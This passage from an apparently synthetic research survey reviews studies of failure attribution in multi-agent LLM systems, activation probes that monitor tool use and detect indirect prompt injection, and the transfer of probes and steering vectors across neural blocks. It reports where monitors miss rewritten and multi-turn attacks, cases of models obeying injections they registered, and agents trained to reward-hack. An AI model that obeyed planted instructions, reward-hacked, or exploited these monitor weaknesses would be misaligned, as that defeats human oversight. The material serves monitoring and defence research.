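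The methods also fail in different ways. Binary search cannot return to a half it has discarded. If the judge chooses the right half 80% of the time, it will make five correct choices in a row only 33% of the time. Step-by-step stops at the first false alarm. If each harmless step has a 5% chance of triggering one, the method will reach a mistake at step 20 only 38% of the time. All-at-once avoids both problems, but the judge has to find one step in a long text.

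When GPT-4o was the judge and also received the task's correct answer, step-by-step had the best step accuracy on Who&When's shorter runs, at 26%. All-at-once reached 13%, below the 19% for random guessing. On TraceElephant, the same judge did better with all-at-once (28%) than with step-by-step (17%). Chen and colleagues suggest that TraceElephant's longer traces overloaded the step-by-step prompts. Teams therefore need to test the methods on traces like their own.

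A judge that is often wrong about single runs can still identify which component causes the most failures across many runs, which is enough for developers to decide what to repair first. On the runs from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, all three methods agreed with the human labels that the web-browsing agent caused the most failures.

### What a fuller trace adds

Who&When records what each agent produced but not the input it received. In the parcel example, such a trace contains the search agent's "12 kg" but not the web page, so a judge cannot tell whether the agent misread the page or the page was wrong. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of Who&When's failures cannot be reliably attributed by developers from outputs alone.

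TraceElephant contains traces of 220 failed runs. Of these, 91 come from Magentic-One, 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Each trace contains every step's inputs and outputs, along with metadata such as the agents' instructions, their tools and the system's code. The benchmark also includes software for re-running each system.

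Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the runs. Before they discussed uncertain cases, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. The paper describes dividing the runs among the annotators in that round, so it is unclear how many runs had labels from more than one person when these figures were calculated.

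The best method that only reads traces, which the paper calls "static agentic", gives the judge tools to list all outputs and open any step's input. The table shows its accuracy with and without parts of the trace, and the effect of adding the replay method described below.

| What the judge has | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Trace without metadata | 57% | 23% |
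| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Trace without inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace and replay | 67% | 33% |

The paper's headline improvement of 76% is a relative increase in step-level accuracy, from 17% to 30%. Missing inputs reduce step-level accuracy more than missing metadata does, which is a reason to record the optional text fields that tracing software often leaves out.

The judge in these tests was again GPT-4o, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the absolute figures. The judge also knew the correct answer to each task or, for software repairs, the test results. Judging without this information is closer to the situation of an operator investigating a complaint, and the static agentic method then reached 59% at the agent level and 26% at the step level.

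Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One. Step accuracy was 8% for mistakes in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. A poor plan may have no visible effect until many steps later, when another agent's search fails.

### Re-running the system from a suspected step

A judge's answer is a hypothesis, and engineers can test it by changing the suspected step and running the system again. In the parcel example, they would restore the system's state just before step 2, tell the search agent to check which model the weight belongs to, and see whether the charge comes out as €10.

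In TraceElephant's version, the judge proposes up to three suspect steps and writes down what each should have produced. Software then replays the run to the suspected step, changes that step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and lets the system continue. The judge checks only whether the next three steps match the expected output and whether the old problem returns. Chen and colleagues stop there because chance differences accumulate over a longer run and many systems would fail later for other reasons. The test can therefore show that a change improved the next few steps, but not that it would have made the run succeed.

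Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The percentages for the three systems correspond to 73 correct answers out of 220 runs, up from 67.

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, continues the replay to the end of the task. It divides a trace into attempts, starting a new one wherever the traced system made a new plan. For each attempt, it hypothesizes which step caused the failure, edits the plan or instruction at that step, and runs the rest of the task three times. DoVer counts the hypothesis as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit but make little or no progress.

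On three sets of web-research tasks, between 18% and 28% of the edited runs succeeded. Between 29% and 67% of the hypotheses were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the edit. For example, one browsing agent received an edited instruction to go straight to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases.

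A successful re-run after an edit does not by itself show that the edit repaired the failure. Agents built on language models behave differently from run to run, so a failed task may succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. If that happened 30% of the time, at least two of three unedited re-runs would succeed in 22% of cases. Engineers should therefore compare edited re-runs with unedited ones. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, so a successful edit shows one place where a repair works, but not whether that step was the only cause.

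Replay also requires saved states, which ordinary logs do not contain. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures because they could not replay the published traces. For a robot or a payment system, replay would also require a simulator or a way to undo actions.

### Asking the judge's activations

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether judges fail because they lack the information they need or because they do not use it in their answers. They first prompted recent models directly on Who&When.

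| Model | Correct steps, algorithm-generated systems | Correct steps, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 of 63 (51%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 of 63 (52%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 of 63 (43%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 of 63 (46%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 63 (51%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts are inferred from them. Every figure for the first group is a whole number of 63rds, and every figure for the second is a whole number of 28ths. These sizes are plausible, because Who&When has 126 and 58 runs in the two groups and the researchers needed some for training. Twenty-eight runs are too few to rank the models on the hand-built system, since a score of 36% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 54%. The table shows that recent models do much better than GPT-4o did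 in 2025 but still miss about half or more of the labelled steps.

The researchers then ran each whole trace once through seven small open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and saved each model's activations at the last token of every step. They trained a linear probe to give the labelled step a high score and all other steps low ones. On a new trace, the probe predicts the step with the highest score.

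The probes beat the same models' written answers in all 14 combinations of model and test group. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the probe found 30 of 63 steps in the first group, while the best of three prompting methods found 9. In the second group, the probe found 8 of 28 steps and the best prompting method found 2. The probe nearly matched Claude Opus 5 in the first group, but the comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on other labelled runs from the same benchmark.

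Zheng and colleagues call this difference the "knows-but-won't-say gap". To close it they use an intervention called grafting, which acts on attention heads. A head is a part of a transformer layer that assigns a weight to each earlier token and copies information from tokens in proportion to those weights. Grafting has three steps:

1. Find the locator heads. When the model is about to answer, each head's weights are spread over the trace. Adding up the weights within each step gives the step to which the head attends most, and this counts as its vote. The researchers keep up to five heads whose votes most often matched the labels on training runs.
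2. Find the writer heads. These contribute most to the step number that the model actually outputs, whether or not it is correct. The researchers again keep up to five.
3. Connect them. On a new trace, the locators vote. If their votes are 4, 4, 7, 4 and 9, step 4 wins. Software then changes the output of each writer head to make the number 4 more likely:

z_i ← z_i + β (|z| / |v_i|) v_i

Here z_i is the output of writer head i, v_i is the direction that raises the score of the winning number, |z| is the length of the combined output of the heads in that layer, and β sets the strength. This is a form of steering whose direction changes from trace to trace according to the vote. The method needs labels only to choose the locators.

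Grafting also had higher step accuracy than the best prompt in all 14 combinations, although in one the difference was a single run (3 of 28 instead of 2). Agent accuracy was lower with grafting than with the best prompt in three combinations, including the largest Qwen model on the hand-built system (32% instead of 64%). The paper's text and results table sometimes give different figures, such as 16% and 21% for the best prompt with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen.

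With a large enough β, the model will output whatever number wins the vote. Grafting's accuracy may therefore mostly measure how good the vote is, and the paper does not compare grafting with the vote alone. An engineer who only wants the answer could use ordinary code to print the winning number.

### Does a decodable signal show that the model "knows"?

A probe detects only a correlation, so the pattern it finds could be the model's assessment that a step is wrong, or something simpler.

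A probe could learn to prefer early steps if annotators often chose them, because activations carry information about where a token is in the text. Zheng and colleagues report no baseline that uses position alone. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a small attribution method that adjusts its scores for position, and reports that the method has better step accuracy on Who&When than language-model judges. Zheng and colleagues also do not explain how they chose which layer's probe to report. They trained two probes per layer, and picking the best of dozens on the test runs would inflate the result.

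The faulty step may also be identifiable from its wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested newer benchmarks, including Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping those that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scores each step from its words alone, without seeing the task or any other step. It found the labelled step in all 311 runs of one system and in 95% of runs of another. Since the classifier could not compare a claim with earlier evidence, either the mistakes were obvious from the wording or the insertion had left traces in the text.

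They also tested a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B, using a different benchmark, AFTraj. The probe found 78% of the inserted errors but only 31% of the failures that agents had produced on their own. GPT-4.1, answering in words, found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the agents' own failures. Part of the probe's gap may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures were inserted. On agentic tasks alone, the gap shrank from 47 points to 8.5, with wide uncertainty.

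These results show that a high probe score needs to be compared with the scores of simple classifiers that see only the position or the words of a step, tested on the same runs. They do not refute the mechanistic study. Its runs failed naturally and people labelled them, so traces left by inserting failures cannot explain its probes' success.

A more direct test would change whether a step is wrong without changing its wording or position. In the parcel example, engineers could edit the web page recorded in the trace so that it gives 12 kg for the right parcel, which would make the search agent's unchanged message correct. If the probe's score for step 2 drops, the activations reflect a comparison between the message and its source. If the score stays high, the probe is probably responding to something else.

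Researchers could test whether the model uses what the probe reads by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's own answers get worse. Grafting does not test this, because it adds a signal to the writer heads instead of removing one the model already has.

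## Do monitors that read a model's activations still work when the model uses tools?

After training, a probe's weights w and b stay fixed, but the state h that it reads depends on everything in the model's context. Developers may train a probe on short user messages and then connect the model to a retriever and tools. The context can then include web pages, database rows, error messages and the model's own earlier replies. The model's weights haven't changed and no software reports an error, but the probe now classifies vectors unlike those it was trained on.

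In a longer context, harmless text has more chances to produce a high score, and a short harmful passage makes up a smaller share of the text. Tool results also add text that the user may not have written. A request to delete files has a different meaning on a web page that an agent is summarising than in a user's message. Over many turns, messages that each look innocent can also add up to a harmful purpose.

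Probes are still useful here because the activations exist before the model has written a tool call, so a monitor could stop the call before any software runs it.

### Short attacks in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues studied in detail how input length affects their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. To test the probes on long inputs, they added code repositories to requests, and the harmless prompts they built this way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

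A probe that averages scores over all tokens, and raises a warning when the average is positive, can miss a harmful token in a long prompt. For example, if one harmful token scores 10 and n harmless tokens score −1 each, the average is (10 − n)/(n + 1), which is negative when n exceeds 10.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

f = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

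Here y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it. The learned vector v determines each token's score, and the learned vector q determines how much that score counts. If q·y is 8 for the harmful token and 0 for the others, the harmful token counts 2,981 times as much as a harmless one. With 1,000 harmless tokens, the result is 7.2 and the probe raises a warning. With 900,000, the harmless tokens together outweigh the harmful one, and the result is −0.96.

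The team's MultiMax design drops the average:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

The probe adds up the highest score in each learned direction v_h. With a single direction, the invented prompt scores 10 at either length. Because the probe uses the maximum, one unusual harmless token can raise a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one in ten million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 8.6% of the time.

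The team chose a compromise design for further tests. It computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. The table compares it with the other designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
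| Average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Highest window (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe triggered too rarely on long contexts, although they write that such probes trigger too often. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks, which matches the invented example. Training it on long prompts fixed this, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. An automated search over about 2,500 probe designs also found designs similar to MultiMax, which suggests that taking a maximum is a good way to handle long contexts.

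The full evaluation used nine test sets. The four harmless ones were ordinary short requests, long requests, and single-turn and multi-turn questions about legitimate security work. The five attack sets were short, long and multi-turn requests, requests altered with publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards), and requests that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose.

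Better designs largely solved the problem of length, but not the problems in the last two columns of the table. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of rewritten attacks. The training data had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help with those. The team reports no significant reduction in the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

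None of these tests involved tools. The probes read what a user sent to the model, and the team did not examine whether a probe could stop a run partway through. The tests with long prompts show that a probe can find a harmful request among large amounts of code, which is similar to finding one among retrieved documents, but they don't show what happens once the model has begun to act.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

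The Gemini team divides work between a probe and a language model in a setup called a cascade. The system accepts a prompt when its probe score s is at most t₀, flags it when s is at least t₁, and sends it to the language model otherwise.

The team's method for choosing the thresholds starts with the language model classifying every prompt. It then transfers prompts to the probe from the two ends of the score range, at each step choosing the transfer that adds the least error per language model call avoided. Some transfers reduce the error because the probe is right about prompts that the language model gets wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than either part alone.

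The team measured this with a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04%, and the selected probe had 2.64%. The best cascade's advantage over both is uncertain. The researchers also picked it using the test data, which makes its advantage look somewhat larger than it would be on new prompts.

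Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, the cost of a cascade depends on how many prompts reach the language model. If 8% do, the cascade would cost about 8% as much as sending every prompt to the language model, assuming the uncertain prompts are average in length. The paper's main figure gives 8% for the best cascade, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. A cascade that called the language model less often still did better than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

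These savings may shrink in a tool-using system. If tool results push more scores into the uncertain range, so that 40% of cases go to the language model instead of 8%, the language model runs five times as often. Operators can easily track this share for signs that the probe is receiving unfamiliar inputs. The second classifier reads the same tool results as the agent, including any text planted there to mislead a language model.

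### Reading a tool decision before the call

Tatsat and Shater (2026), researchers at the bank Barclays, tested probes on tool use directly in *Beyond the Black Box*. They wanted to know whether a model's activations show, before the model acts, that it needs a tool and how risky the next tool call would be. They studied the open-weight models GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

Their data came from Nemotron, an NVIDIA collection of recorded multi-step runs with tools. They cut each run off just before every decision so the probe could not use the model's output at that step. They used the correct next action in the dataset to label whether a tool was needed. They assigned risk levels to the tools by keyword. Searches and other read-only tools counted as low risk, tools that create or write something as medium, and tools that log in, send messages or execute commands as high.

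The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the context and average its activations over the last 32 tokens, at six layers of GPT-OSS or four layers of Gemma.
2. Pass each layer's average through a published SAE to get a list of features.
3. Join the lists and keep the features that best separate the classes. The tool-need probe kept 200 features for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma, and the tool-risk probes kept 1,000.
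4. Train a linear classifier on those features. The tool-need probe outputs one probability, and the tool-risk probe outputs one for each tier.

On Nemotron decisions held out from training, the tool-need probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half of the decisions needed a tool, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The GPT-OSS probe correctly flagged 760 of the 1,027 decisions that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that did not.

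The tool-risk probe had higher accuracy, 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, but most calls were low-risk, and always answering "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. The counts for high-risk calls are more informative. For GPT-OSS, the probe identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls and rated 17 as low-risk. For Gemma, it identified 61 of 89 and rated 21 as low-risk. A bank could use such a probe to select calls for extra review, but not to approve calls automatically.

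Tatsat and Shater also trained probes on the raw activations, without the SAE step. They then tested both kinds of probe on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with different tools and a different format, without retraining the probes or changing their thresholds.

| Test (share of correct answers) | GPT-OSS, raw | GPT-OSS, SAE | Gemma, raw | Gemma, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
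| Tool need, held-out Nemotron | 81.8% | 75.3% | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Tool risk, held-out Nemotron | 94.0% | 90.3% | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| Tool need, BFCL | 84.7% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Tool risk, BFCL | 52.2% | 46.6% | 52.9% | 43.7% |

The raw probes outperformed the SAE version in every held-out comparison. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this but defend the SAE version because an auditor can look up which features caused a warning.

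How useful that is depends on the features. For tool risk in Gemma, the top features had labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication", which an auditor could understand. But the study's keyword list puts password tools in the high-risk tier, so the probe may just detect conversations about passwords. For tool need, the top features were labeled with phrases such as "numbers and numerical data" and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences". An auditor could learn little from these about why the model needed a tool. The study has no baseline classifier that uses only the words of the conversation, so it's hard to know how much the activations add.

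To test whether the top features mattered, the researchers set them to zero and ran the probe again. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed four of ten decisions. For Gemma, removing 200 reversed one of ten. But they changed only the copy of the features sent to the probe, so the change could not have affected the model's behavior. As Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, the experiment therefore shows which features the monitor relies on, not what causes the model to call a tool. Testing that would require writing the altered activations back into the model and letting it continue.

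### Does the tool-need probe transfer?

The BFCL results for tool need look strong, since all four figures are higher than the matching scores on Nemotron. The missing comparison is again with a constant answer. The paper doesn't state how many BFCL decisions needed a tool, but its other figures imply the share, t. GPT-OSS itself decided wrongly in 16.4% of steps. It missed 10.8% of the calls it should have made, and made a call in 56.3% of the steps that needed none. So

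0.164 = 0.108t + 0.563(1 − t)

and t is about 0.88. Gemma's figures give the same value. If these rates cover the same steps as the probe scores, a monitor that always answered "tool needed" would have been right about 88% of the time, which is as good as the best probe in the table and better than the other three. The result is therefore weak evidence that the signal transfers. Separate error rates for steps with and without a needed tool would settle the question.

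Tool risk transferred poorly by any measure. In a five-step trading example from the paper, the probe rated every step high-risk, although the labels were one high, two medium and two low. Part of the problem is that the researchers had to label BFCL's tools using risk tiers they had designed for Nemotron.

Tatsat and Shater conclude that thresholds need recalibration for a new set of tools. This is probably right, but they cite as evidence the models' high rates of unnecessary tool calls (56.3% for GPT-OSS and 98.5% for Gemma), which don't measure how often the probes were wrong.

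The probe looks more useful as a check for missed calls on familiar data. When the researchers replayed held-out Nemotron runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 258 of these 343 failures. The published rates also imply about 865 steps in which the model correctly made no call. If the probe's false-alarm rate on those steps was the same as in the main test (23%), it would have raised about 200 false warnings, and only a little over half of its warnings would have been correct. That many false warnings might be acceptable if a warning only makes the agent recheck its decision, but not if it interrupts a person.

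*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) supports acting on such a signal. A linear probe predicted whether the model needed a tool, and software then wrote the opening words of the model's reply to match the prediction. This balanced accuracy and efficiency better than two prompt-based methods.

### Detecting instructions planted in tool results

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not request. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect a model's exposure to these injections. They count a turn as exposed if the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it.

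The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They combined its four groups of tasks with four system prompts and six styles of attack, which gave 92 valid settings. They trained a linear probe on eight of these. The hardest test used 16 settings in which the tasks, the system prompt and the attack style were all new to the probe.

Across eight open-weight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on this test. Probes with random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The researchers chose each model's best layer by its score on the same test, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the largest model, Kimi-K3, with 0.977 in the main text and 0.960 in an appendix.

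Other tests make it less likely that the probe had learned only the quirks of one benchmark. Without retraining, the probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.965 on a mixture of two other benchmarks. A probe trained in English scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of the tasks. With small training sets, the probe did much better on its training data than in new settings, but this gap narrowed as the training set grew.

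Monitors scored much higher when they read the activations just before the model began its reply than just after it had written a tool call. The best scores at these two points were about 0.98 and 0.79 in Qwen3-8B, and about 0.94 and 0.71 in Qwen3.5-9B. A monitoring probe should therefore run when the tool result arrives rather than when the call is ready to execute.

In another experiment, the researchers ran the text of the other models' traces through Qwen3-8B and applied Qwen3-8B's own probe to its activations. The probe did about as well as the probes trained on the models that had produced the traces. An operator who rents a closed model could therefore monitor it with a small open one, but would give up a main advantage of probes, because the second model has to process the whole text. The next section covers a different technique, moving a probe between models through an adapter.

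Qwen3-8B had no part in the other models' decisions, so its activations can only reflect the text of the trace. The probe may work mainly as a good text classifier that detects a planted instruction, and a high score need not indicate anything specific to the model about to act.

The researchers also examined what kind of text the probe detects by asking each model which of 128 statements fitted its situation and comparing the answers with the probe's scores. The general statement that injection risk was present was never the best match. For two Qwen models, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. A user may legitimately ask an agent to follow the instructions in a file, so developers should test such a probe on harmless instructions as well as planted ones.

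### Correct warnings and unsafe actions

A model can produce a strong exposure signal and still obey the injection. In the full set of runs, Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's goal in 24% of the traces that contained an injection, although its exposure probe had an AUROC of 0.976. GLM-5.2 obeyed in only 0.4% of such traces, so nearly every correct warning about that model would concern an attack that was going to fail anyway. Probes trained to predict whether an attack would succeed had a lower AUROC on held-out data, between 0.83 and 0.89.

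To show where the signal was lost, GPT-5.4 was used to classify the model's written reasoning and next action in 634 Qwen3-8B turns where the probe had correctly detected exposure. In 31% of the turns, the reasoning did not address the risk at all. In 47%, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not respond safely. Only 22% combined an explicit defensive judgment with a safe action. These percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the turns came from the most successful attack settings and GPT-5.4 alone assigned the labels.

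The team then used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score exceeded 0.5, software began the model's reasoning with a short reminder that the tool content was untrusted, and repeated it for the next three turns. On the hardest settings, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B.

Most of this reduction came from the reminder, not the probe. Adding the reminder at every turn worked about as well against attacks (3.6% and 0% succeeded) but disrupted ordinary tasks more. Qwen3-8B completed 54% of ordinary tasks with the constant reminder, 69% with the probe-triggered one, and 66% with no defence. For Qwen3.5-27B, a simple warning attached to every tool result was nearly as good as the probe, with 0.1% of attacks succeeding and 89% of ordinary tasks completed. The probe is most useful when a defence works but is too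 disruptive to apply at every turn.

In some failures, the model repeated the reminder's distinction between the user's task and the planted one, and then made the tool call the attacker wanted. The probes also detected attacks that a language model had revised until they worked, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But those attacks were revised only to deceive the agent, so the result doesn't show that the probes would detect attacks designed to evade them.

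Activation scores can also fail to match behaviour when nobody is attacking. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) examined agents fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). One Falcon model had an average activation score of 0.999 but never used the explicit exploit in a test environment, while a Qwen model with a lower score of 0.894 had an exploit rate of 0.45. The paper concludes that activation scores alone are "not uniformly sufficient" for monitoring and supplements them with information about the context.

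### Recalibrating a probe

When a probe does badly in a new system, engineers need to know whether its ranking or its threshold has failed. If bad cases still score above good ones but all the scores have moved, a new threshold is enough. If the two groups now overlap, no threshold will separate them, and the probe needs new training data.

A change in how common the positive cases are is the easiest to correct. Let π be their share in the training data and π′ their share in the new setting. The corrected probability p′ follows from

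logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). About 52% of GPT-OSS's Nemotron test decisions needed a tool, compared with roughly 88% in BFCL. If the training data had the same share as the test data, the correction adds about 1.9, and a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.82. The formula assumes that decisions of each kind still produce the same activations as before. New tools and formats can break that assumption, so engineers also need examples from the new system.

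Harmless examples are usually easy to collect. An engineer who can tolerate a 1% false-positive rate can score 2,000 harmless runs and set the threshold so that only the 20 highest scores exceed it. This controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many attacks the monitor misses. To measure that, the engineer needs labelled attacks that involve the same tools and contexts of similar length.

Retraining a probe may not require many labelled examples. Dong and colleagues' Qwen3-8B probe reached an AUROC of 0.909 with 256 training examples, although simulated attacks are easier to label than real ones. Replacing the model takes more work, because the probe has to be retrained and the best layer can change. The best layer was 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and 34 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. Dong and colleagues recommend choosing the layer on a small calibration set and keeping the final test data separate, so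 that the test fairly estimates how the monitor will perform.

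## Do interpretability tools still work when neural blocks are joined?

Engineers often build a model by joining neural networks that other teams trained separately. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and an adapter converts those vectors into inputs for a language model. An engineer may already have a probe, an SAE or a steering vector for one of these blocks. Whether it still works in the combined model depends partly on what the adapter preserves.

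### What a linear adapter preserves

The simplest adapter multiplies the activations h by a fixed matrix P, so the next block receives Ph. Before the adapter, a linear probe computes w·h (plus a constant, which does not matter here). After the adapter, a probe with weights u computes

u·(Ph) = (Pᵀu)·h

where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. The two probes agree for every possible h only if Pᵀu = w. Because Pᵀu is a weighted sum of P's rows, an exact replacement exists only if w is also such a sum. In linear algebra, this means that w lies in P's row space.

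Adding a steering vector αv before the adapter changes its output from Ph to Ph + αPv. The vector therefore arrives as Pv.

Suppose P keeps the first two of three coordinates, so its rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A probe that reads the third coordinate has w = (0, 0, 1), which is not a weighted sum of those rows, so its reading can't be recovered from P's output. The steering vector v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0). Steering still works if the first coordinate produced the desired effect, but fails if the third did, in which case the remaining 0.6 can only cause side effects.

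An adapter that outputs vectors with more dimensions than its inputs can preserve all the information it receives. It does so if its columns are linearly independent, because its row space then contains every input direction w. Losses are more likely when an adapter reduces the number of dimensions or merges several image patches into one.

Real systems differ from this case in three ways. First, many adapters are nonlinear, so the same vector can have different effects on different inputs. For example, if an adapter replaces negative numbers with zero, adding 0.6 to a coordinate of 1 changes the output by 0.6, but adding it to a coordinate of −1 changes nothing. When v is small, the adapter's output changes by about J(h)v, where J(h) is the Jacobian, the matrix of the adapter's derivatives at h.

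Joint fine-tuning, which trains the connected blocks together, can also change where information is stored. If training swaps the first two coordinates of an activation vector, a probe that reads the first will read the wrong one, although no information is lost. A steering vector can reach later layers unchanged but have a different effect because training has changed those layers.

When the data is restricted, a lost probe can seem to still work. If the third coordinate always equals the sum of the first two in the available data, a new probe with u = (1, 1) reproduces the old one perfectly. But new inputs or steering can break this pattern. For example, adding v raises the third coordinate by 0.8 but the new probe's output by only 0.6.

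### Tools that work unchanged

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took steering vectors from text-only models and used them in vision-language models built on those models. They used Gemma 2 vectors in two sizes of PaliGemma2, and Llama 3.1 vectors in Idefics3. They did not fit a map between each text model and the vision-language model built on it.

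The researchers made the steering vectors in three ways, using sentences about concepts such as counting or spatial relations. The "mean shift" method takes the average activation of the word expressing the concept and subtracts the average activation of the sentence's other words. The other two methods used SAE features and linear probes. The researchers chose the best layer and strength on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, and then tested the vectors on 150 other questions.

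Steering with mean shift raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on spatial questions from 76.0% to 83.3%, and Idefics3's from 73.3% to 80.7%. Each gain is only 11 more correct answers. The largest gain in counting was 3.3 points, and some combinations did worse than no steering. The best of 30 prompts raised or lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

PaliGemma2-3B gained most when the researchers added the vector only at text tokens. When they added it only at image tokens, using mean shift, the three models' spatial accuracy changed by +2.7, −0.7 and +3.3 points. They always added the vector inside the language model, after the adapter, so the experiment mostly shows that a language model's old steering vectors can still work after visual training, not that they can work across an adapter.

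The vectors also worked on five other datasets without a new search for layer and steering strength, although the tokens to steer were chosen using small validation sets. Mean-shift vectors raised scores by 7.6 points on average, SAE vectors by 6.0, probe vectors by 3.9 and prompting by 1.0. Much of the mean-shift gain came from CLEVR, a set of counting questions about simple shapes, where Idefics3 rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without CLEVR, the average mean-shift gain is about 4.6 points.

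These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement depends on the vector's direction. A random vector of the same length, tuned the same way, would be a useful control, especially since a vector for object attributes also improved answers about spatial relations.

Directions can also pass through an unmodified adapter. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used this to name features in the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added one SAE feature's direction at every position, and asked the attached language model to describe the image. The description, such as "thin branches with dark berries", becomes the feature's label.

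The usual labeling method shows the language model the five images that activate a feature most, either with the inactive areas hidden or with a heatmap of the activity. Each label was tested by having an image generator draw it and measuring whether the feature was more active on those pictures than on random ones. The table gives the AUROC for middle-layer features.

| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
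|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five most activating images | 0.723–0.791 | 0.768–0.775 |
| Both together | 0.788–0.838 | 0.823–0.833 |

Steering alone is the weakest method, but it complements the others. Steering with random vectors of equal length or randomly substituted features did substantially worse, so the labels depended on the direction added. Steering also avoids a bias of the usual method, which may label a feature "bird" when the feature responds to the branches behind the birds. Larger language models gave better labels. However, if a feature has no effect beyond the adapter, the language model still receives what looks like a blank image and cannot describe the feature.

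### Tools that work after a fitted map

Two separately trained models need not use the same coordinates, but they may arrange concepts in a similar shape. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1) in model A, while they are (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in model B. Rotating A's coordinates 90 degrees counterclockwise gives B's coordinates for both words. If "wolf" is (0.8, 0.6) in A, the same rotation predicts (−0.6, 0.8) in B, even though "wolf" wasn't used to find the rotation.

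Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether such rotations can transfer steering vectors. They built each vector from the model's derivatives instead of from example texts:

v_t = Jᵀu_t

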